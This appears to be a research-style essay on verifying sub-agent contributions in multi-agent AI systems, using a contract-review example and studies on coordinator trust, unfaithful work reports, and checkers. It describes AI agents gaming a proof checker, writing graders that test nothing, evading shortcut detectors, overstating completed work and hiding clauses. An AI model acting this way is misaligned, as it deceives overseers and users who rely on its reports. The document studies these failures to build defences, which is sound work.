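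The coordinator cannot read or change files, so it relies on sub-agents for everything it learns or does. Some tasks let it choose how many sub-agents to consult, and others require exactly two or all four. Tasks also differ in what the coordinator sees about each sub-agent. Some hide the sub-agent's identity. Others show its model, its tier (frontier or cheaper) or whether it belongs to the coordinator's model family, and this information may be true or false.

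Eight models, among them GPT-5.6-Sol, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2, acted as coordinators. All eight ran in the OpenCode harness, four also ran in OpenClaw, and four in Pi. The resulting 16 systems attempted 30,240 runs, of which 27,826 were valid, meaning the coordinator had consulted the required number of sub-agents.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored the runs, judging, for example, which responses the evidence contradicted, whose advice the coordinator followed and how much harm remained at the end. To test the model, experts rescored 96 runs. It agreed with them in 92.7% of those runs on whether the risky sub-agent had stayed in charge despite a contradiction. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72. That is decent agreement on a small sample, and the percentages from TrustFork include the model's scoring errors.

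TrustFork only partly concerns output poisoning, because the risky sub-agent often gives dangerous advice, or does something dangerous itself, without making a false statement. But as with output poisoning, the coordinator has to choose between contributions without seeing the evidence behind them.

### Whether there is a conflict to notice

Although three of the four sub-agents were honest, coordinators in OpenCode often had no sign that anything was wrong. Nothing contradicted any response in 73.2% of tasks when the coordinators could choose how many sub-agents to consult, and in 48.8% when they had to consult all four.

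Consulting more sub-agents also brought in more support for the bad advice. Among tasks in which at least one sub-agent returned an unsafe response, hearing all four raised the share with evidence against the risky response from 16.2% to 35.2%, and the share with evidence for it from 39.0% to 64.5%. Honest sub-agents can supply evidence for a risky response by checking the wrong thing. In one run, two of them certified a newly installed malicious add-on after looking at its folder structure and description. In another, a sub-agent sent to verify a summary read the same tampered web page as the first sub-agent and repeated the harmful deletion.

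Ordinary failures leave more clues than deliberate deception. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, with no attacker involved. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed. An honest mistake is likely to conflict with other evidence because nobody has tried to hide it, whereas a deceptive sub-agent can choose to misreport the contracts that no other sub-agent will open.

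A false contribution is more likely to conflict with other evidence if something other than the sub-agent records what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report a task as complete when the state of the system shows that it isn't. On one benchmark, the rate of such false reports was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44% to 52% where none could. The settings also involve different kinds of task, so verification may not explain the whole gap. A model given the full record and asked whether the agent had succeeded often missed the false reports.

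### Whether the conflict reaches the coordinator

A coordinator may never see evidence that a sub-agent has found. In TrustFork, a safer response was visible to the coordinator in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode and 51.3% in Pi, but only 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when the harness had launched every sub-agent the coordinator asked for. The risky sub-agent ended up in charge of carrying out the work in 19.7% to 22.2% of tasks across the three harnesses.

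In one OpenClaw run, for example, the coordinator asked one sub-agent to inspect an archive and another to install it. The inspection hit a request limit and never returned a result. The installation went ahead, and the coordinator confirmed only that the expected files were there. The archive was malicious, and a sub-agent later ran the program inside it.

The harness only partly explains how often coordinators received a safer response. Within OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 received one in 61.0% of its tasks and Minimax-M2.5 in 7.0%. Whatever the harness, a coordinator that consults only one sub-agent will miss a warning that another could have given.

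Conflicts can also go unnoticed when the coordinator combines the contributions. The last stage of one design in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) joins the sub-agents' outputs without comparing them, and this design contained errors less well than designs with some form of verification. If a coordinator did this with the contracts, "90 days' notice" and a risk score of 5 could both appear in the final report, twenty pages apart, and the buyer would have to spot the mismatch.

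### Whether the coordinator weighs the conflict correctly

TrustFork found that coordinators acted on the risky response in 72.0% of the runs in which contradicting evidence reached them. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100.0% across the 16 systems and was above 50% in 14 of them.

The 72.0% is a plain average of the 16 rates, so a system with few such cases counts as much as one with many. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* doesn't give the number of cases behind each rate. In a separate count of failure types, it lists 760 runs in which a sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction. That would average fewer than 50 per system, so some of the rates may be based on small samples.

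The rate counts runs in which the coordinator adopts the risky response or lets it govern what the sub-agents do, even though a coordinator can adopt part of a response and still avoid the damage. Kimi-K2.6 had a rate of 100.0% in OpenCode but the second-lowest score for final harm there (13.6 out of 100). GPT-5.6-Sol had the lowest rate in OpenCode, 48.6%, and a higher harm score of 20.5. The coordinators also couldn't open files to settle a disagreement themselves, whereas a coordinator with the contracts on file can.

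When all four sub-agents replied and one recommended a dangerous action, the coordinator had a safer response available in 84.0% of tasks, but that response determined the outcome in 25.0%.

Coordinators also miss correct answers when nobody is trying to mislead them. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Beyond the Strongest*, that gave several agents very hard science questions. At least one agent was right on 95.5% of them, but the combined system answered only 87.4% correctly. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, because the questions are multiple-choice and a coordinator has no good reason to believe an agent that guessed correctly by luck.

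The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied support the same conclusion. In 88% of the runs that contained evidence against the error, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on that evidence. Something flagged a problem in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response removed the error. These figures overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because the sample includes only failed runs, and a run in which an agent noticed and fixed the problem would probably have succeeded.

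How a claim reaches a coordinator can matter more than its content. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) reports a 180-trial experiment in which coordinators received the same fabricated statement either as a message from a fellow agent or as a result returned by a sub-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted it from a fellow agent, but they did adopt it from a sub-agent. They may have treated the sub-agent's reply like the output of a tool, which is normally a reliable record of what the tool found.

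If that result holds more widely, it is a problem for hierarchical systems, where nearly everything a coordinator reads is a result it asked for. The same work reports that adoption fell to 0 of 180 for every model tested when a verifier quoted the original source to the coordinator. A verifier that stated the right answer without quoting the source did measurably worse with only one of the three models.

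The choice of model seems to matter a good deal for whether a coordinator notices a false contribution. The eight coordinators in OpenCode had the same harness and tasks, but they acted on a contradicted response at rates from 48.6% to 100.0%, and none was good at this step. Bappy and colleagues, by contrast, conclude from their attacks that vulnerability comes from the structure of a pipeline and hardly at all from the model, and success rates were similar across their three models.

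### How displayed identity affects trust

A coordinator that can't see the evidence may rely on what it knows about the source instead. TrustFork tests this by changing the labels on the list of sub-agents. Each percentage here is out of the tasks with one kind of label, across the eight coordinators in OpenCode.

| Change to the label | What the coordinator did | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
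| Families reversed | Obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Families reversed | Let the risky response govern execution | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Two models exchanged | Gave work to the risky sub-agent | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Two models exchanged | Adopted the risky response | 56.2% | 70.8% |
| Tiers reversed | Consulted the risky sub-agent first | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The labels still influenced the coordinator after it had received evidence that should have overridden them. In tasks with contradicting evidence, swapping two models' labels raised adoption of the risky response from 58.0% to 69.9%.

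The near-tripling in the first row is the most striking result but probably the least reliable. With true family labels, the coordinators reportedly adopted the risky response in 55.4% of tasks, which is higher than the rate given for obtaining it. They can't adopt a response they haven't obtained, so the two figures must describe different sets of tasks. The increases of about 15 percentage points in handing out work and adopting advice are more reliable. In the paper's three side-by-side examples, both the labels and the models behind them change, so the examples can't show the effect of a label alone.

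True labels can mislead too. When the four sub-agents came from different families, the one from the coordinator's own family received about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even split would give it. A model's name may help a coordinator judge how capable a sub-agent is, but not whether it has just read a forged amendment or has instructions from someone else.

Family also seemed to affect whether a correction worked. When the contradicting evidence came from one sub-agent of another family, the coordinator still preferred the risky response in 3.3% of tasks, compared with 24.0% when it came from one of the same family. This difference may partly reflect the order of consultation. The risky sub-agent had been consulted first in 61.2% of the same-family tasks and only 23.6% of the others, so the coordinator may already have favored its response more strongly in the same-family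 tasks. There are other reasons to want corrections from another family, since related models may share errors.

### Whether the correction comes before the action

When all four sub-agents had replied and contradicting evidence had arrived, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the coordinator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. Some of that gap may come from the tasks themselves, because obvious dangers are easier to spot early. But late correction was also at a disadvantage, because once a sub-agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained at the end in 96.1% of cases.

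Late discovery was common in ordinary failures as well. Wang and colleagues found that the error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, and that the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run's length later. In between, the agents could keep building on the error.

A coordinator that is writing a report has more time to notice a false contribution than one that is deleting files, because it can revise the draft until it sends it. Suppose it discovers the change-of-control clause in contract 47 after drafting its advice. It can quickly correct the row, but it may already have used that row to estimate the company's value, decide which suppliers to ask about and tell another sub-agent which contracts to skip. It has to remember to redo all three.

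Checks before action were less common where the coordinator received fewer of the safer responses. Independent checks finished before the action in 46.8% of tasks in OpenCode, 37.0% in Pi and 19.0% in OpenClaw. Risk spread in 26.4%, 29.4% and 34.1% of tasks respectively. We would expect this order if early checking helps, but the comparison covers only three harnesses. Across all 16 systems, the rank correlation between checking and the spread of risk was a modest −0.39.

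### Three attempts at a defence

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* tests three changes to the harness, all with Minimax-M3 as the coordinator. The first hides the labels by replacing every sub-agent's name with a neutral letter in both the list and the replies. The second verifies the labels by confirming that the model behind each sub-agent is the one on the list and rejecting any mismatch. The third prevents a sub-agent from changing anything until it has made a fresh, read-only check of the evidence.

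The score for final harm runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hiding labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Proving labels genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Checking before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

No defence lowered final harm in all three harnesses. Hiding labels lowered it only in OpenClaw. Checking before action lowered it only in OpenCode, by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Proving the labels genuine raised final harm in all three. The proposed explanation is that proof makes a label more believable, so the coordinator relies on it even more, though the sub-agent behind it is no safer.

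Hiding labels looks better on other measures. It improved 20 of the 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses), and the score for failing to recognise a risk fell by 6.2 to 9.1 points. It adds little overhead in OpenClaw and Pi, but in OpenCode it raised the time per task from 153 to 270 seconds. It also deprives the coordinator of any accurate information the labels contain about which sub-agent is suited to a job. The results don't show whether any of the defences made the coordinator more willing to drop a contradicted response, because they omit the measure behind the 72.0% figure. They also cover only one of the eight coordinators.

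Checking before action may have had a weak result because the sub-agent making the change is also the one that checks the evidence. The harness blocks the change only until that sub-agent has looked at the evidence. This could stop a careless sub-agent, but a deceptive one can look at the evidence and carry on as planned. In the contract case, the sub-agent that hid the clause would have to reopen contract 47 before sending its table, but it would read the clause again and send the same row.

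## Checking a contribution against evidence

A stronger defence is for the coordinator to accept a claim only on evidence the sub-agent could not have made up, such as the text of contract 47 in the buyer's files or a log that the harness wrote. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) likewise defines work as "verifiable" when evidence outside the model's own narrative can show whether it succeeded.

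### From a contribution to a verdict

The coordinator first splits the contribution into individual claims. The row "either party, 90 days' notice" for contract 47 contains at least three: the contract has a notice clause, both parties can use it, and the period is 90 days. The row also implies a fourth claim, which is false, that the contract cannot end any other way.

The coordinator requires a precise source for each claim, such as "contract 47, clause 14.1", because a file name alone leaves 5,000 words to search. The source should be an original document, since another sub-agent's summary would itself need checking.

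The coordinator or the harness then fetches the passage from a store that the sub-agent can read but not change. If the sub-agent pastes the passage into its message or supplies a copy from its own working folder, the coordinator sees only the sub-agent's version. Fetching the whole section around the passage also helps, because an important clause may appear two paragraphs later.

Next, the coordinator checks whether the passage supports the claim. If it does, the coordinator keeps the claim. If it doesn't, the coordinator rejects the claim and removes any work already based on it. If the source is missing or ambiguous, the coordinator sends the claim to a stronger model or a person.

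Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system called SAURON that works much like this. It grades an agent's finished work against a list of requirements. A model called the investigator looks through the evidence and proposes claims in the form

a = (x, t, ℓ)

where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is its exact location. A separate component retrieves whatever is at ℓ. It compares exact values mechanically, and passes claims that need interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the passage. If it can't retrieve anything at ℓ, it rejects the claim. SAURON marks a requirement as met only if verified claims support that verdict.

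The researchers tested SAURON on 637 pairs of runs by a personal-assistant agent, each pairing a run that had a planted failure with a clean one. It detected 97% of the failures and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Two other judging systems did worse even though they had the full record of each run, detecting 74% and 84% of the failures and raising false alarms on 7% and 13% of the clean runs. When an agent's action had left the files unchanged, both of these systems flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. All the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and SAURON's developers built the test.

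In another experiment, the researchers switched off parts of SAURON and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses failures or raises false alarms. Removing access to the record of the agent's actions lowered F1 by 0.15 from 0.96. Removing the separate check of each claim lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. The separate check is probably worth more to a coordinator, because a sub-agent may have a reason to invent claims, while SAURON's investigator has none.

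SAURON also gives its investigator the reason it rejected a claim, so the investigator can correct it. A coordinator should be more careful when explaining rejections to a sub-agent it suspects, because each explanation shows the sub-agent what the check tests for. The coordinator should at least keep the rejected versions and notice if the sub-agent keeps resubmitting the same claim with new support.

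### Matching quotations

The check that takes the least work is to search the source for the quoted words. A text search can do this for thousands of quotations, and the arguments in a contribution can't affect the result. However, *ResearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, found that faithful quotations regularly fail to match exactly, because extracting text from PDF files breaks words and changes quotation marks. Its software removes such differences from both texts before comparing them. The software doesn't accept a passage for similar meaning alone, since an invented quotation on the right subject would then pass.

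Quotations that join separate fragments are harder to judge. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions on Canadian law, sorts quotations by how closely they match the Act they cite. It keeps a category for quotations assembled from fragments that each appear in the Act word for word, because joining the opening words of a provision to one of its subparagraphs can be legally valid. A deceptive sub-agent could use the same method to leave out the clause about a sale, so the coordinator should fetch all the text omitted between the fragments.

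Matching a quotation to the source document proves that the words are there, but not that they mean what the sub-agent takes them to mean. For example, clause 14.1 of a contract may read "either party may terminate on 90 days' notice", as the sub-agent reported, while clause 14.3 ends the contract as soon as the customer changes owners.

### Asking a second model about support

When a sub-agent paraphrases, software can't verify the claim by searching the source for its exact words, so the coordinator may ask a second model whether the passage supports the claim. Models often accept a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested this on legal citations by replacing the cited page with another page from the same case. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of these swaps and GPT-5 caught 55.5%. GPT-4o caught 60.6% but also wrongly flagged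 34.9% of the correct citations.

A text search would have caught many of these mistakes. Most of the altered examples contained a word-for-word quotation, and in 92% of the ones that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page. Newer models may do better, but it still makes sense to run the text search first. Similarly, the instructions in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tell the checker to reject a citation if the cited case doesn't exist, without looking at its quotations or its account of the ruling.

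The coordinator also has to ask the right question. If it asks whether clause 14.1 supports "90 days' notice", an honest and competent model will answer yes. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) distinguishes evidence that directly supports one necessary fact from evidence that is sufficient for the whole claim. Clause 14.1 directly supports the notice period, but it does not show that the contract can't end in another way. To test that, the coordinator should give the second model the complete termination section and ask whether the row omits any way to end the contract.

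### Recalculating and re-running

If a contribution contains a total, an average or a ranking, the coordinator can take the inputs from the source and compute the result itself. In one example from Sanayei and colleagues, an agent's saved report put a month's Amazon spending at $1,147, but the account data it had retrieved came to $1,832.48. Recalculation shows whether the number follows from the inputs, but not whether they are the right inputs. Suppose a sub-agent reports that the three contracts make up 2% of the company's spending on supplies. The division may be correct, but the figure leaves out that the factory would stop without those suppliers.

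For software, the coordinator can rerun the code and its tests in a clean environment. *Beyond the Text* (2026) applies the same idea to research papers written by agents, running the code behind a paper and linking the resulting logs to the claims they support. These logs are much stronger evidence than a statement that an experiment worked, but producing them can take as long as the experiment did.

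A passing test shows that the code did what the test required under the test's conditions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that incomplete checks can reward partial solutions, and that an agent able to edit the test data may make an incorrect solution pass. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes some tests that the agent never sees. Its grader also reads the agent's changes alongside the test output, so it can detect whether the agent has tampered with the tests.

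A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty either. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined ten announcements by a coordinating agent that it had fixed a fault in its platform's code. They could not confirm four of the fixes at the stated location. Two of the four were in a different file and one was in a different folder. In the last case the code was present after all, and they could not reproduce their negative verdict. The sample is tiny, and Lei and Lei run the platform themselves. Still, these cases show why a coordinator should reject a claim that gives the wrong location, but look further before concluding that the sub-agent lied.

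### Comparing a status report with the execution record

To check a status report such as "Read all 200 contracts in full" against the execution record, the coordinator needs to know which files the sub-agent opened and how much text the tool returned from each. SAURON's document-reading tool returns 8,000 characters by default, while a 5,000-word contract has roughly 30,000. A sub-agent with a similar tool could open all 200 files and see only about the first quarter of each. It could then miss the termination clauses, which often come near the end.

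*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* lists several distinctions that matter when comparing a report with a record, such as planned versus executed and attempted versus succeeded. Checking whether an attempt succeeded requires a second source, because the record may show that a sub-agent issued a command to save a file even though the file never changed. Sanayei and colleagues therefore check the record against the final state of the files.

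The largest direct study of such reports is *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). It uses SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. The researchers call a claim unfaithful if the agent's records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. They first looked at claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They were able to classify 339 of these, some of which belong to more than one category.

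| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported a new fix as deployed and healthy, but the health check concerned an older version. |
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported that all changes to a web form were in place, but some of the page's controls were unchanged. |
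| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without having isolated the cause. |

Agents that made false claims had often done real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the user's request was still open. A coordinator that saw the 225 passing tests in the record might well have accepted the report.

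These cases can't show how common unfaithful reports are, because a user had to notice each problem and the agent had to admit it. To measure this, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and selected one report from each where they could, which gave 467. They excluded 16 reports as outside the study's scope and another 16 whose eligibility they could not settle. One author compared the remaining 435 with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

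That figure includes careless mistakes, and even true statements that the agent had no grounds to make, so it is not a rate of lying. The real share of reports with an unfaithful claim could be higher, because Yang and colleagues did not count claims they could not confirm or refute from the records. The sessions came from public projects whose developers had agreed to share their logs, and company projects may differ.

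Yang and colleagues also built a detector that runs on GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the record up to that point, identifies the claims it can check and compares each with the record, guided by the four categories. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. It found 86.98% of the unfaithful claims (its recall), and 90.93% of its alarms were correct (its precision). The same model with only a simple request to find unfaithful claims had a recall of 59.71% and a precision of 78.75%, so telling a model what to look for helps a good deal.

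The published rates imply that roughly 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. The detector would then have missed about 63 of them and raised about 42 false alarms. Its precision would be lower with more reliable sub-agents. If only 2% of claims were unfaithful and the detector's error rates stayed the same, precision would be

(0.02 × 0.8698) / (0.02 × 0.8698 + 0.98 × 0.0224) ≈ 44%

where 0.0224 is the share of faithful claims that it wrongly flagged. More than half of its alarms would be false, so a coordinator should treat an alarm as a reason to look at the evidence and not as a verdict.

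Yang and colleagues did not test the detector on agents that were trying to evade it, and they warn that training agents against an imperfect detector may teach them to evade it. A deceptive sub-agent that knows about the execution record can also make the record look right, for example by opening contract 47 and reading it to the end before leaving out the clause.

### Finding what a contribution leaves out

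Checking claims gives a sub-agent a reason to make fewer of them. Yang and colleagues note that an evaluation that rewards only the absence of false claims favours omission. The coordinator therefore also needs to start from the sources and check whether the contribution leaves out anything relevant.

In the contract case, the coordinator can require one row for each of the 200 files on its own list. Counting the rows is a good first test, but a table with 200 rows may list one contract twice and leave out another, so the coordinator should also compare the file numbers in the table with those on its list. Each row should include a yes-or-no answer to the question about a change of ownership. The sub-agent could then hide the three clauses only by writing a false "no" for each.

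The coordinator then searches the original files for terms such as "change of control", "ownership", "merger" and "assignment". Suppose it finds these terms in 60 contracts. Reading 200 tokens around each match takes 12,000 tokens, less than 1% of the full text. Most of the matches are harmless, such as a clause on who owns the designs. In contracts 47, 112 and 163, however, the passage ends the agreement if the company is sold, so the table's "no" is wrong for all three.

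Finding nothing would have been weaker evidence. Sanayei and colleagues point out that a search without matches doesn't show that something is absent from material the search didn't examine. A scanned contract may contain no searchable text, so the coordinator should check how many words the software extracted from each file. A lawyer may also have written "if the Customer becomes a subsidiary of another company", which contains none of the four terms. To catch this, the coordinator could read every termination section itself. At 400 tokens each, the 200 sections total 80,000 tokens, which is 6% of the text and fits in its context window. The coordinator would still miss a clause in a schedule at the back.

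The coordinator can also ask the sub-agent to quote, for each contract, the passage that speaks most strongly against the purchase. An honest sub-agent that left out the clause only to be brief will mention it, while a deceptive one has to either reveal it or quote something milder. If it quotes a limit on compensation for late deliveries in contract 47, the coordinator can compare that with the clause it found by searching. The sub-agent's choice is hard to defend if the assignment mentioned the planned sale. The request is less useful for a contract in which the search found nothing, because the coordinator has no passage to compare with the answer.

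Like closed questions, these checks find only the kinds of omission the coordinator thought of. They also can't show that the seller left out a document unless another record points to it, such as a payment to a supplier with no contract on file.

### When an agent games the checker

A checker can have faults, and an agent may find them. Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026, according to The Indian Express. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents were told not to cheat and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof step by step. They could exchange messages, and the system added every accepted proof to a library that all of them could read.

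The checker looked for banned words, compared the submitted code with what it expected, and ran the code through Lean. These checks did not fully establish that a proof solved the intended problem. One agent found a way to turn a hard problem into a trivial one and still pass. The trick spread to other agents through the library and messages in about 27 minutes. Before that, the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately. They used the trick to pass the other 34. A coordinator that counted accepted proofs would have reported a perfect result, even though almost half of the proofs were worthless.

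About 14% of the agents used the trick, 24% exposed it and 62% remained unaware of it. Those who exposed it had read suspicious proofs in the library, and at least one tested the weakness independently before filing a report. Several proposed a better check, which would run in an isolated environment and compare the statement a proof establishes with the intended one. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not withdraw a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring their reports in real time.

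The experiment shows that a false result can pass a formal-looking check and still be obvious to anyone who reads it with the original question in mind. We can't infer from this one experiment how often agents would cheat in ordinary work, because its incentive was unusual. Once the system had accepted a proof, nobody else could claim that problem, so honest agents lost out to faster cheats.

A checker may also test nothing from the start. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes agents that built coding exercises for training other models. Each exercise needed a grader that failed the original code and passed the correct solution. The agent that built an exercise also wrote its grader. A script that simply reports success takes much less work to write than real tests, and in the first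 runs the agents often wrote graders that ran no real tests.

The K2 team added software that looked for known shortcuts, and the agents got around it. The team then had a model read each grader and the record of its run to confirm that the grader ran real tests and gave different results for the original and the corrected code. The report doesn't state how often agents wrote empty graders, or how many of them the model missed.

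One remedy is to test the checker before trusting it. *WorkRover* (2026), which generates office tasks for training agents, requires each checker to reject untouched and faulty work, and to accept a correct solution and valid alternatives that other attempts produced independently. A coordinator could test its own checks in the same way, by giving the quotation matcher a sentence that appears in no contract and the second model a real clause from the wrong contract. If either check accepts its bad input, it needs to be fixed before the coordinator relies on it for the 200 rows.

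Models that judge whether evidence supports a claim can also be manipulated through the text they read. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still mislead SAURON's model-based checks with text written to sway them. Showing the model only the claim and the original passage reduces this risk, but it doesn't help much if whoever wrote the passage is the one trying to deceive.

### When checking is worth the cost

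Checking a search result takes much less work than the search itself if the sub-agent reports where it found the result. The sub-agent may read a whole contract to find one clause, but the coordinator needs to read only that clause. Arithmetic and quotations are also easy to check. Checking a claim that something is absent can take as much work as making the claim. SAURON cost 23% less than its closest rival when it checked requirements for the personal-assistant tasks, but two to three times as much as the alternatives when it had to rule out whole categories of error in a long record.

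Checking several claims together costs less when they concern the same source. Sanayei and colleagues found that investigating each requirement separately cost 63% more and was no more accurate. For the contracts, this means fetching a termination section once and checking the whole row against it.

A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, d is the probability that the check would reveal it, L is the loss from relying on a wrong claim and c is the cost of the check. If a hidden clause in contract 47 would cost the buyer $2 million, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of concealment and a 90% chance of finding it make the check worth $1,800. Reading one section costs a model a few cents. Having a lawyer read the full contract might cost $500, which is still worth paying here but not for a supplier of office plants.

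A coordinator can use a sub-agent's past errors to estimate how likely a contribution is to be wrong, but only if the sub-agent is honest. A deceptive sub-agent is more likely to lie when an undetected error would do a lot of damage. Similarly, the K2 team's instructions for delegation tell the parent agent to verify the "load-bearing" details in another agent's report before relying on them. The coordinator may only be able to check a sample of the rest.

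A correct final result doesn't prove that each contribution was correct. The K2 team acknowledges that it labelled an agent's session in its training data according to whether the parent agent's final solution passed, without judging the delegated work separately. A session could therefore get a positive label even if the agent returned a false report that the parent ignored.

### Judgements that no source settles

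No passage in the files can prove that contract 47 deserves a risk score of 5, but the coordinator can separate the facts behind the score from the weight given to them. For example, it might set a rule that a contract scores 5 if it ends on a sale and the buyer has no other supplier for the part. The sub-agent then supplies the facts, with pointers to the files, and the coordinator applies the rule. To lower the score, the sub-agent would have to misstate a fact, which is easier to catch than a lenient opinion.

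Such rules still need interpretation. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed the 65 cases, out of 2,586, in which SAURON disagreed with human judges. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed. The rest were about how to read the requirement, which SAURON had usually read more strictly than people did. For example, "no other supplier" could mean that nobody else makes the part today, or that nobody could start making it within a year. The coordinator should settle the meaning before it sees the scores, or it may choose the reading that suits its draft.

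Part of the judgement can't be checked against the contract, because whether a supplier would use its right to leave depends on its relationship with the new owner. The coordinator should ask someone at the buyer who knows the supplier, since a panel of judging models would have no better evidence. If nobody there knows the supplier, the advice should present the clause as fact and the supplier's likely reaction as the sub-agent's opinion.

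## Sampling, planted questions and track records

A coordinator that searches every termination section can still miss a clause in a schedule at the back of a contract. To rule that out, someone has to read the whole contract. At $500 per contract, a lawyer would charge $100,000 to read all 200. If the buyer will pay for only 20 readings, the coordinator has to choose which 20 contracts the lawyer reads and decide how far to trust the 180 unchecked rows.

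### Checking a random sample

Suppose d of the N rows are false and the coordinator checks m rows at random. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, m) possible samples, and C(N − d, m) of them contain only true rows, so

P(miss every false row) = C(N − d, m) / C(N, m)

The chance of catching at least one false row is 1 minus this, assuming that a check always exposes a false row. With 3 falsified contracts out of 200 and 20 checks, the fraction simplifies to

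(180 × 179 × 178) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.73

so the coordinator catches the sub-agent only about 27% of the time. A 90% chance takes 107 checks, which would cost $53,500.

| False rows out of 200 | 20 checks | 50 checks | 107 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 54% |
| 3 | 27% | 58% | 90% |
| 10 | 66% | 95% | over 99% |
| 30 | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

Random sampling deters widespread cheating well but only weakly deters a few chosen lies. A sample can also come back clean when many rows are false: if 26 of the 200 rows were false, checking 20 at random would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

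The sub-agent has to hand in the complete table before the sample is drawn, or it could be honest about only the sampled rows. The harness should draw the sample with a random-number generator, since a sub-agent running on the same model as the coordinator might guess which contracts the coordinator would pick.

### Weighting the sample by stakes

The coordinator can do much better by checking valuable contracts more often. In the earlier example, the three contracts carried 60% of the money at risk. Suppose the harness draws five contracts, with probabilities proportional to the money at risk, and may draw the same one twice. Each draw has a 40% chance of missing all three, so all five draws miss them with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. The buyer therefore has about a 99% chance of catching the sub-agent, at a cost of at most $2,500.

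This depends on the right weights. If the coordinator weights contracts by spending, and the three suppliers account for only 2% of it, the coordinator will catch the sub-agent in 20 draws 33% of the time, hardly better than with an unweighted sample. Each row's weight should reflect what the buyer would lose if that row were wrong, and the weights shouldn't come from the sub-agent being tested.

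A deceiver that knows the weights will look for the contract where a lie pays best. If the coordinator checks contract j with probability p_j, and a false row would cost the buyer w_j, one lie there causes an expected loss of w_j(1 − p_j). To keep that loss at or below some tolerable amount t, the coordinator needs

p_j = 1 − t / w_j

for every contract with w_j above t. With t at $20,000, it would check a contract 20% of the time if a hidden clause would cost $25,000, and 99% of the time if it would cost $2 million. At that point it may as well always check. Contracts below $20,000 need no checks under this rule, but a few random ones would guard against mistakes in the weights.

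### Planted questions

The coordinator already knows the answer to a planted question, so software can mark it immediately, whereas someone has to work out the right answer to each row in a sample. Planted questions are well established in crowdsourcing, where companies give small tasks to large numbers of people online. They are usually called gold questions there, or "honey pots", a name that *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) records. According to the survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), they are used to estimate the accuracy of the whole output and how far to trust each worker.

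For the contracts, the coordinator could take a few agreements from an old deal that a lawyer has already read, change the names and add them to the pile. A careless sub-agent will get these wrong about as often as it does the real ones, but a deceptive sub-agent will pass because it has no reason to lie about an ordinary contract. To catch a deceptive sub-agent, the coordinator has to plant contracts that the sub-agent would want to misreport.

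Suppose three planted contracts contain change-of-control clauses with important suppliers, and the sub-agent finds six such clauses, three of them real. If it can't tell which are real and hides three at random, it goes undetected only if it picks all three real ones. There are C(6, 3) = 20 ways to pick three clauses, so the coordinator catches it 95% of the time, compared with 27% for 20 random readings. If the sub-agent hides one clause, the coordinator catches it half the time. The check doesn't work at all if whoever compromised the sub-agent told it which three suppliers to leave out.

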